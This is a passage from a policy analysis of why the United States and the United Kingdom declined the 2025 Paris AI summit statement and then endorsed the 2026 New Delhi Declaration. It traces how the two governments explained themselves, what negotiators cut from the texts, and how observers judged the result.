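Hallam, drawing on Vance's speech, attributes the refusal to opposition to regulation. That explains the speech well, but it explains the refusal poorly because the statement creates no rules for companies and mentions neither the GDPR nor the Digital Services Act. One of the statement's priorities is to help innovation thrive.

The clause most likely to worry American technology companies is about avoiding "market concentration". Even on this, Vance seemed to agree with the other governments, since he warned against an industry "dominated by massive players" and promised "big tech" and "little tech" a level playing field. The European hosts also leaned toward deregulation, with Macron and Ursula von der Leyen both promising to reduce bureaucracy.

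The administration may still have wanted to show Europe how strongly it opposed regulation, and a refusal did that more clearly than a signature followed by a critical speech. But if that was the reason, the content of the statement was almost irrelevant, which is hard to reconcile with reports that American officials had asked for specific changes.

The better-supported explanations are therefore dislike of international oversight and the domestic politics of diversity and climate. They are hard to separate because the new administration distrusted the UN, and it distrusted climate policy both at home and abroad. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether it would have signed if the French had changed only the title or removed only the references to the UN. The change of government must also have made refusal easier, since Trump's officials had inherited the text from an administration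 whose AI policy they had just revoked and had not yet replaced.

### Was universal benefit ever the objection?

No source reports that the United States objected to the statement's universal-benefit wording, "the public interest of all, for all and by all". The closest reported complaint is about the word "inclusive", which overlaps with the idea that everyone should share in AI. But the reports connect that complaint to diversity politics, not to a view that AI should benefit only some people.

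Vance himself used milder universal language when he talked about workers "all over the world" and the wellbeing of nations and their peoples. The administration could accept that other countries should benefit from AI as long as they were partners in an American-led industry, but it was much less willing to give every country a say in AI through the UN.

The phrase "by all" implies that everyone should help to build AI. This is harder to reconcile with American policy, since Vance wanted companies to build the most powerful systems in the United States. No official is known to have raised this conflict.

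## Why the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris

Unlike the United States, the United Kingdom gave an official reason for not signing the Paris statement. On the afternoon of 11 February 2025, the prime minister's office said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address hard questions about national security. Ministers repeated these objections for months but never said which words they would have changed.

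The United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign on nearly opposite grounds, but news reports mostly treated the two refusals as one event. An exception was the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, which wrote that the two countries had declined "apparently for contrary reasons" and that the British seemed to find the text "too wishy-washy".

| Subject | Reported American objection | British explanation |
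|---|---|---|
| Global governance | Too much about the UN and multilateralism | Too little practical clarity |
| Dangers of AI | Existential risk should not be mentioned | Too little about threats to national security |
| Sustainability | Opposed the wording | No objection; the UK backed a separate agreement on it |

Like the United States, Britain had changed government since the Seoul summit. Keir Starmer's Labour government replaced Rishi Sunak's in July 2024, so neither government that refused to sign in Paris had signed an earlier summit declaration. Labour had still meant to continue Sunak's work. A UK ministerial letter written the month before the summit said that Britain was "set to play a key role" in Paris.

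### From "national interests" to "practical clarity"

According to UKTN, Politico reported on Monday 10 February, the first day of the summit, that the UK would not sign. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was representing Britain because Starmer had chosen not to attend. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported that Kyle told Politico that day that the UK "was in negotiations" and called the United States an "unignorable force". By then the EU's member states had approved the text.

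Downing Street's explanation became more detailed during Tuesday. At first the prime minister's spokesman would not comment on "live" discussions and said only that Britain would sign up to initiatives "in the UK's national interests" (The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*). Downing Street then said it "hadn't been able to agree all parts" of the declaration, without specifying which parts, according to the BBC. The complaints about governance and national security came later in the afternoon. A spokesman added that the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security" (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025).

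The spokesman also said, "This isn't about the US." Earlier that day, Downing Street had told reporters who asked whether Britain was following the American lead that it was "not aware of the US reasons or position" (Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*). That is hard to take literally, because the American objections had been in the news since Monday. Downing Street may have meant that Washington had not formally explained its position to London. The next morning a junior minister, Alex Norris, denied on Sky News that Britain had sided with the Trump administration, saying, "That's not how we make decisions" (LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, 2025).

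Other people in and around the government described the problem differently. The minister responsible for AI said there were areas "that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). A person close to the government suggested to the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive" (*US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*). That objection fits badly with the official account, because a text without practical clarity does not restrict anyone much. Perhaps some officials feared that vague promises about governance would later become rules.

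### What ministers told Parliament

Members of the House of Lords kept asking for a fuller answer. In a written question tabled the day after the summit, one member asked whether the government intended to suggest amendments to the declaration. Vallance (2025) replied for the government two weeks later in *Artificial Intelligence*. He repeated the two complaints, called the French very close partners and promised that Britain would be an "eager participant" in future summits, but did not mention amendments.

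In April, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, reminded Vallance that Britain had hosted Bletchley and signed in Seoul, and asked whether it was "now going backwards". Vallance said it was "most certainly not" and pointed to the government's AI Security Institute. Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, shows that Baroness Kramer then asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details". Kramer assumed that the government had wanted words removed, although it had publicly complained that the text contained too little.

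The Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, tried again on 7 July during questions about AI and the news media. Baroness Twycross, the minister answering, said she wanted AI "to work for everyone" and promised to write, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the letter, dated 24 July, Twycross (2025) repeated almost word for word the explanation the government had given since February, without making it any more specific. She added that future British legislation on AI must fit "a broader global approach to AI security".

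### What Britain did sign in Paris

Downing Street pointed out that it had signed two other agreements at the summit. One was the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France led with two UN bodies, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists ten supporting governments, including the UK, Chile, Germany, Kenya and South Korea, but not the United States. Supporters endorse a vision of using AI to advance the UN's development goals, especially those on climate and the environment, but the coalition describes itself as "not binding".

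Britain therefore probably had no general objection to the word "sustainable" or to working on AI through the UN. Starmer's government had also accepted the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue in September 2024.

The other agreement was about cybersecurity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Agencies from 17 other countries also signed, including Canada, India and Singapore but not the United States or China. The document explains how attackers can tamper with a model's training data, extract confidential information from the model, or alter its inputs to change how it behaves. It advises companies to limit how much an AI system can do without human approval, depending on the risk, and encourages governments to develop shared standards for testing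 security.

This is the kind of practical detail that Britain said the leaders' text lacked. But the document is about protecting AI systems from attackers, and it has little on the dangers that were the focus of the Bletchley summit. It was also easier to sign because it is technical guidance written by specialists for other specialists.

### The case that Britain wanted a stronger text

The official explanation is plausible because the Paris statement had little on safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who was in Paris, told Sky News that its promise of an open and inclusive process was "completely meaningless" as a plan for safety (Carroll, 2025, *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*). In a RUSI commentary, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet argued that the refusal could be read as "willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy". They thought Britain might also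 want to use its safety expertise as an advantage in the AI race.

Kyle also took positions unlikely to please the Trump administration. The Times article *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reported that, the day before the refusal, he said Britain would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including those of American companies, and would not soften its online safety rules to appease Washington.

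Britain's complaint about governance may also have referred to something specific, because the final text relied on the UN and no longer mentioned the network of national AI safety institutes, which Britain had helped to start. British officials could reasonably have considered the institutes a more practical basis for cooperation, though none is known to have said so.

This reading has two weaknesses. No public record shows Britain proposing stronger language on security, although ministers had several chances to describe any proposals. Britain had also hosted the Bletchley summit and promoted its declaration, which was also vague about global governance. The government could have signed the Paris text and said that it wanted more on security at the next summit.

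### The case that Britain followed the United States

Britain had strong reasons to avoid a disagreement with Washington. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, which would affect British exporters. According to the BBC, the UK did not plan to retaliate immediately, because it was trying to stay on good terms with his administration while building closer ties with the EU. *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, suggested that the refusal might be more a signal to markets and trade partners than a major shift in policy.

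British AI companies also wanted American investment and partners. Tim Flagg, the chief executive of their trade association UKAI, "cautiously" welcomed the refusal because it kept open opportunities to work with the United States. He also doubted that the industry could easily meet its growing need for energy while being environmentally responsible. Matt Warman, a former digital minister and UKAI director, told The Times that Britain was right to pursue American investment. But he thought some areas needed international cooperation, and feared that the failure to agree on wording was a sign of more disagreements to come.

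The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green wrote in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that the UK's refusal seemed to come from "strategic alignment with the US" and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. They inferred this from the circumstances, as did most people who gave the same explanation.

The closest thing to inside evidence concerns a different decision, the delay of the UK's AI bill. Labour had promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but anonymous party sources told The Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they hoped to please the Trump administration (TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). If the sources were right, the government was willing to adjust its AI policy to help relations with Washington. In April, Vallance was still promising only a consultation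 later in the year.

However, no source reports that American officials asked Britain to refuse. Australia, Canada and Japan signed despite their own close ties to the United States. Vance's speech cannot have prompted Britain's decision, since Politico had reported the decision the day before he spoke.

Critch and Luke argue in *The UK in the AI regulation debate* that the real causes were domestic. Labour had made economic growth its "number one mission", and in the government's first months Kyle had commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan from Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit. The plan, published in January 2025, calls for a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030, and for zones where companies can build data centres more quickly. It also advises Britain to keep its advantage over "other more regulated jurisdictions".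 The government's science adviser told a parliamentary committee that "if you overregulate in fast-moving technologies you kill them", which is very close to what Vance said in Paris.

Critch and Luke show that Labour's interest in light regulation was not simply a reaction to Trump. But that interest explains the government's domestic policy better than its refusal to sign, because the Paris statement did not require any regulation.

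Britain's complaints about the text were probably sincere, but they seem too mild to explain the refusal alone. A government that "agreed with much" of a non-binding statement would normally sign it, especially when a close partner was the host. Britain would very likely have signed if the United States had. Once the United States had decided not to, Britain could act on its reservations without refusing alone. Signing would also have set it apart from the Trump administration in the same week as the new tariffs.

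### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

Three days after the summit, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and work with the Home Office to set up a team on criminal misuse. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

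The new name supports the official explanation, since the government had just complained that the Paris text neglected security. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, and the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Governments had left both the report and that danger out of the Paris statement.

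But the announcement also stressed that the institute would not work on "bias or freedom of speech", three days after Vance had attacked ideological bias in AI and promised to protect free speech. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name and the disclaimer were mainly about presentation, and an American audience was likely to approve of both. The AI Now Institute worried instead about the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' weaknesses could threaten national security.

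In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) called on "the democratic world" to maintain its leadership in AI. He said this would keep British people safe and make them "the first to benefit" from the prosperity AI would bring. This differs greatly from the Paris statement's "for all and by all", though it is not quite race framing, because he did not say that others would lose. No British official is known to have objected to the Paris wording, and the government's explanations never mention it.

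### Criticism of the refusal

Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, accused the government of risking its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI by not signing. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the charity's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, called for bolder action against AI-generated misinformation. Full Fact had a particular reason to want the government to sign, since "information integrity" was the only area of risk that the Paris statement named.

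Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. His institute shared part of the government's complaint, as it had also called the statement too weak. But it hoped the refusal was not a rejection of "the vital governance AI needs". Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a non-profit, told Computer Weekly it was unclear whether Britain objected to anything in particular or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

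When reporters asked whether the government was worried about upsetting France, the prime minister's spokesman said no. He said Britain had always wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset" and cited the government's continued support for the AI Safety Institute. That was a fair answer to anyone who thought Britain had abandoned safety, but it did not explain why signing a weak statement would have made the institute's work harder.

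Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital thought the statement mattered less than the money and institutions that came out of the summit, such as the sustainability coalition and Current AI, the new public-interest platform. Britain joined the coalition but was not among the nine founding members of Current AI.

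## New Delhi, February 2026: the United States and the UK endorse a declaration again

A year after refusing to sign in Paris, the United States and the UK endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China and Russia. India published it on 21 February 2026, the day after the summit closed. Donald Trump was still president and Labour still governed Britain, so this time a change of government cannot explain why the two countries changed their positions.

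In the year between the two summits, the Trump administration described AI as a race even more strongly and became less friendly to the UN.

### American policy between the summits

On 23 July 2025 the White House released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which Trump had ordered in his first week in office. The plan says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and that victory will bring prosperity and security "for the American people". Its opening argument, quoted by Asia Times, is that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan compares the contest to the space race, but allows that American allies could share in the victory. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, identified China as the rival.

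This is race framing in the full sense. In January 2025 Trump had written only of "dominance", and in Paris Vice-President JD Vance had not named China.

A month later the UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact. Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel* dates the resolution to 26 August 2025. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, governments, campaign groups and international organisations. They will publish their findings every year.

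The United States had accepted both bodies under President Biden, but Trump's officials attacked them. On 24 September, South Korea's president chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI (CADE, *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The same article reports that the General Assembly held a launch meeting for the dialogue the next day. Most governments there wanted more cooperation, especially to help poorer countries catch up. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* found that the United States "was alone in pushing back" and that Kratsios seemed sceptical even of voluntary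 agreements. Axios (2025) warned that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster.

### The vote on the UN panel

On 12 February 2026, a week before the leaders met in New Delhi, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

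Although the vote was on the 40 names, the United States objected to the panel itself. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records the American representative calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

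That last remark connects two motives that were hard to link in Paris, where none of the reported American objections mentioned rivalry. At the UN, the United States cited the technology's importance to international competition as a reason to keep the organisation away from AI.

Nobody else made that argument. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of an expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions. The British representative wanted the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. China's representative asked them to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue".

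### The seven pillars

The New Delhi Declaration begins with a Sanskrit phrase that its drafters translate as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The Indian government had already been using the phrase as a motto, and the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) calls it India's "national vision". The governments derive from this phrase their belief that AI's benefits should be "shared by humanity". They also want to work out how AI could "serve humanity", and end by hoping for "a prosperous future for humanity". A second Sanskrit phrase, "the world is one family", introduces the passage on access to AI resources.

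The rest of the text has seven short parts, which the Indian hosts called chakras, or pillars. Each refers to at least one initiative from the summit's working groups. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the text with the list of endorsing countries.

| Pillar | Initiative | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on access to basic AI resources | "Take note" |
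| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI | "Take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note | "Recognize" |
| Science | A network of scientific institutions that use AI | "Take note" |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "Take note" |
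| Human capital | Principles on retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development | "Take note" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure | "Recognize" and "take note" |

The declaration describes at least one initiative under every pillar as voluntary, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. The declaration uses "we will" only once, in a promise to "foster shared understanding", with the condition "while respecting national sovereignty".

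Governments that endorsed the declaration took note of the charter on access, which is a much smaller step than joining it. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) report in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter, a non-binding text about sharing resources. More than three times as many endorsed the declaration, which includes a sentence about sharing benefits.

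The declaration focuses mostly on benefits, one of the three universal claims that governments have made about AI. The claim that everyone should have a say has almost disappeared. A trace remains in the hope that all countries will be able "to develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens", since this includes developing AI as well as using it. But each country is to do this for its own people, whereas in Paris governments had written of a public interest that belonged to everyone.

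### The missing vocabulary

The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "inclusive", "sustainable" or "governance", or the phrases "human rights" or "United Nations". The Paris statement contains all of them.

| Subject | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal benefit | "Of all, for all and by all" | "Shared by humanity" |
| Inclusion | In the title and the priorities | "Access" |
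| Sustainability | In the title and the priorities | "Energy efficient" systems |
| Safety | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| Risk | Risks to information integrity | "Potential security aspects" |
| The UN | Support for its panel and dialogue | "Existing international and other initiatives" |
| Global governance | A priority | Not mentioned |
| Human rights | Mentioned | Not mentioned |

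The decline in references to "safety" began earlier. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. In the New Delhi declaration, only "secure" and "trustworthy" remained of the Biden administration's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

In New Delhi, governments kept a few of the terms favoured in Paris. They mention open-source AI and say that policy frameworks should promote "the public interest". That phrase appears in a subordinate clause of a sentence about enabling innovation, whereas in Paris the public interest was the purpose of a new platform backed by $400 million.

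The governments wrote only that AI's benefits should be "shared", but some accounts of the declaration added words that the text lacks. *Key outcomes from the 2026 AI Impact Summit*, by the British industry association techUK, has a heading about nations aligning on "Inclusive AI". The Indian government's own summary, as reported in The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026), was that AI's benefits must be "equitably shared". The state broadcaster also used "equitably" in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

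A country that sells AI services abroad can reasonably claim to share their benefits, because the buyers gain too. Sharing them "equitably" would also require someone to consider who gets how much. The Biden administration had accepted the phrase "shared equitably around the globe" in the annex to the Seoul Declaration.

### When the words disappeared

The text was final by 10 February, apart from small corrections and the list of names. The Council of the European Union circulated a copy that day, and on 13 February it sent delegations another copy for the EU's formal approval, with the same wording. The seven terms were already missing from both copies.

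The copy of 10 February is labelled "revised", so there was at least one earlier draft. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January, announces that the European Commission meant to discuss a declaration with India, so negotiators may have had about a month to work on the text. Unlike before the Paris summit, no earlier draft seems to have become public, so outsiders cannot compare the wording line by line.

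The pillar names offer indirect evidence. Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025) listed "Inclusion" and "Safe & Trusted AI" among the summit themes the government announced in September 2025. On 8 February 2026, two days before the Council circulated its copy, the Press Information Bureau was still using "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" and "Safe and Trusted AI". In the declaration, these became "Access for Social Empowerment" and "Secure and Trusted AI". The bureau had also described the efficiency pillar as a way to "strengthen climate resilience and sustainability". The declaration acknowledges AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources but does not mention the climate.

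Negotiators also renamed one of the initiatives. According to Singh and colleagues, the working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons". DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that it became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. The declaration does not name the platform under the access pillar. The working group on inclusion had produced a document called "Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI". If that alliance was the platform, the negotiators may have left out its name for the same reason they renamed the pillar.

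DGA Group, an advisory firm, concluded that India had softened the text "under external pressure" but did not say from whom. The United States is the obvious candidate, because the subjects that disappeared were the ones it had reportedly objected to in Paris: inclusion, sustainability, the UN and multilateralism. Ten days after the Council circulated its copy, Kratsios told the summit that "climate or equity" were "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and excuses for bureaucracy. His speech also makes the reports of US objections in Paris, which relied on unnamed officials, more credible.

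American pressure is a less convincing explanation for the loss of "safety". Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. India, too, wanted to talk about the uses of AI rather than its dangers, and Tejas Bharadwaj writes in his Carnegie India essay that it had not pushed to include the word in the declaration. By contrast, India had given inclusion its own pillar, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi made it a central theme of his speech, so it is hard to see why the hosts would have removed "inclusive" unless somebody had asked them to.

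### Who endorsed the declaration

On Friday 20 February, when people expected the declaration, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 countries had endorsed it and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. India then held the text back for a day. The wording was by then ten days old, so India was using the delay to find signatories rather than to change the text to suit them.

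The list published on Saturday had 88 names: 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that lends to poor farming regions. The fullest later list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, has 90 countries and the same two organisations. One of the Carnegie India essays mistakenly counts all 92 names as countries and then adds the two organisations again.

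Twenty-six of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley are on that list. The exceptions are Nigeria, which had signed in Paris, and Türkiye, which had not. Six of the seven Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list are on the New Delhi one: the United States, the UK, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The list also includes every member of the EU, 12 African countries (up from eight in Paris) and several governments on bad terms with Washington, among them Russia, Iran and Cuba. Paraguay, the only country to side with the United States in the vote on the UN panel, also endorsed the declaration.

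Some of this support came with reservations. According to DGA Group, the EU declined to back particular initiatives that it thought duplicated the UN's work. Kratsios objected to that UN work in front of the same audience. Both could accept the declaration because it does not mention the UN.

China took a lower profile than in Paris, where it had sent a vice-premier. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science, led a smaller delegation, perhaps because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. Chen spoke about global cooperation on AI governance and the benefits of open source, which have been Chinese themes since Bletchley. China's endorsement is unsurprising, since it has accepted almost every text that promised benefits to developing countries and asked little of China.

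### Kratsios's speech

Kratsios spoke on 20 February, before the declaration came out. News agencies led with his statement that "We totally reject global governance of AI", as in SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had addressed the summit that morning.

In the full text, the rejection is part of a sales pitch. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that AI governance "must be local" because each country has its own needs. He accused the UN's dialogue of keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". He also said that a concern with safety and "speculative risks" protects big companies from competition and isolates developing countries. The claim about big companies repeats Vance's argument from Paris, while the claim about developing countries was new and suited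 an audience in the Global South.

He then offered other countries help, though Vance had announced nothing comparable a year earlier. He said developing countries lack money and technical skill, so four American agencies and a new World Bank fund would pay for AI projects, and a new branch of the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help governments use the technology. A "National Champions Initiative" would let other countries' companies supply part of an AI system built mostly from American chips and models.

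Much of this help is for buyers of American products. Kratsios described the financing as a way for poorer countries to "overcome financing obstacles as they import the American AI stack", meaning the chips, data centres and models that AI needs. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gave him some credit for adapting the offer to countries that want control over their own AI. Even so, Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology available, and said that the "gold standard in AI is made in America".

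Kratsios used race framing and universal-benefit wording in the same speech. He praised the Action Plan as "a strategy for winning the AI race", but also said that the administration was "passionate about sharing the benefits of American AI" and that the technology could lead a revolution "to the benefit of all mankind". He evidently saw no conflict between the two, because he expected the United States to win the race and other countries to benefit by using what it had built.

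### Why the United States endorsed the text

Kratsios did not mention the declaration in his speech, but he warned governments against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic" or that sacrifice "national self-determination". A critic could call the declaration purely symbolic, but could not say that it sacrifices national self-determination.

Brookings suggested that the endorsement might show "some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation", even though the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. This only partly explains the endorsement, because the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which was also non-binding. The two decisions must differ because of what the texts are about or what the United States wanted from the two hosts.

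The content had moved much closer to American policy. In the declaration, governments respect "national sovereignty" and recognise "industry-led voluntary measures". They want policy frameworks that enable innovation "while promoting the public interest", and Kratsios said that frameworks to "safeguard the public interest" were necessary to earn people's trust. These phrases are common enough that India or many other countries could have suggested them. But an American official could sign a text containing them without having to justify it at home, which was not true of "inclusive and sustainable".

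The United States was also making agreements with India, whereas France had nothing similar to offer at the Paris summit. On the Friday of the New Delhi summit, the American and Indian governments signed a separate declaration on AI, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply of chips and other AI components. Nolan described the group as an effort to counter China and saw India's decision to join as a sign of warmer relations after a quarrel over Russian oil. It would have been odd for the United States to refuse to endorse its new partner's main summit text the next day.

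The evidence does not show whether the wording or the partnership mattered more. Either way, the comparison with Paris counts against the idea that race framing drove the United States away from universal promises. The same administration refused the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, although in between it had described AI as a race more openly than before and had voted almost alone against the UN panel. If race framing made universal-benefit wording unacceptable, the New Delhi text should have been harder to endorse. Both texts contained the universal phrase, but the New Delhi text lacked the Paris language on inclusion, sustainability and the UN.

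### Why the UK endorsed it

Britain's endorsement fits poorly with the government's reasons for not signing in Paris. The government had complained that the Paris declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and contained too little on national security. Twycross repeated the first complaint in her letter to the Earl of Effingham. The New Delhi Declaration mentions neither subject. Its passage on security is about making AI systems secure and does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or hostile states.

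Britain refused the Paris declaration for including too little about national security, so it had no obvious reason to accept the New Delhi declaration, which includes less. A British official could fairly reply that the New Delhi text cannot be unclear about global governance because it doesn't mention it, but that doesn't address the objection about national security. The simplest explanation, suggested by the circumstances in Paris, is that Britain was willing to sign a weak text as long as the United States did too.

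British ministers also used universal language around the New Delhi summit. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) promised to use the summit to "deliver benefits for people across the globe". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wanted to make sure that AI "works for everyone", Eastern Eye reported. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, also called for "robust and fair safety standards that protect us all", but the text his government then endorsed does not contain the word "safety".

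### A success or an empty text?

Those who called the declaration a success pointed mainly to which countries had endorsed it. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India said the endorsements validate the idea that a country from the Global South "can set the terms of a major multilateral technology conversation". Bharadwaj noted that all the G7 countries had endorsed the text alongside China and Russia, and credited India with balancing their different approaches to AI. DGA Group called the consensus significant given that the United States and the UK had refused to sign in Paris.

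Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises", and said the American endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate the technology. Nolan thought governments had sidestepped the concentration of computing power and expertise in a few countries and companies. The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

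People who worry about extreme risks were the most disappointed. IAPS found the text "notably mild", with aspirational language taken largely from earlier UN resolutions. It contrasted this with what heads of AI companies said at the same summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought early forms of superintelligence might be "a couple of years away". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and threats to national security "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, but for the second summit in a row the governments' declaration did not mention it.

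The AI companies' promises were also narrower than before. Thirteen companies agreed to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems and to test their models in more languages. In Seoul, companies had promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to release models that exceeded them, although IAPS noted that several had still not published the safety frameworks they promised. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had criticised the Paris statement, but this time he told Nolan, "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign."

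Kak infers too much from the American endorsement, since Brazil, Cuba and the whole of the EU also endorsed the declaration, and AI companies do not write their policies. The declaration is bland because India wanted as many signatories as possible, including two governments that had refused to sign a year earlier, and it got them with a text that no government had a reason to reject.

Singh's claim that India set the terms is half right. India shifted the summit's focus from the dangers of the most advanced models to practical uses in farming, health and education, and the other governments followed. But India failed to keep "inclusion", the name of one of its seven themes, in the text they endorsed.

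## From the UN dialogue in Geneva to the Paris Call, July to December 2026

The declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 does not contain the word "safety". By November, governments were again signing texts about loss of control over AI, outside testing of the most capable models, and alerts after serious incidents, but far fewer signed these texts than had endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States and China took up the same subjects separately, with companies or with each other.

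| Date in 2026 | Text or meeting | Participants | Main demands or commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | First UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | Open to all UN members | Discussion only |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Compulsory testing; a possible new international institution |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump and AI companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |
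| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies at first | Shared evaluation methods, outside testing, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts |
| November | Trump–Xi talks, Shenzhen | The United States and China | "Joint guardrails", without details |
| 23 November | António Guterres's proposal | The UN secretary-general | A global framework within a year |

### The first UN dialogue

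The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva in early July. It was open to every UN member, so it came closer than any other meeting that year to giving everyone a say in AI.

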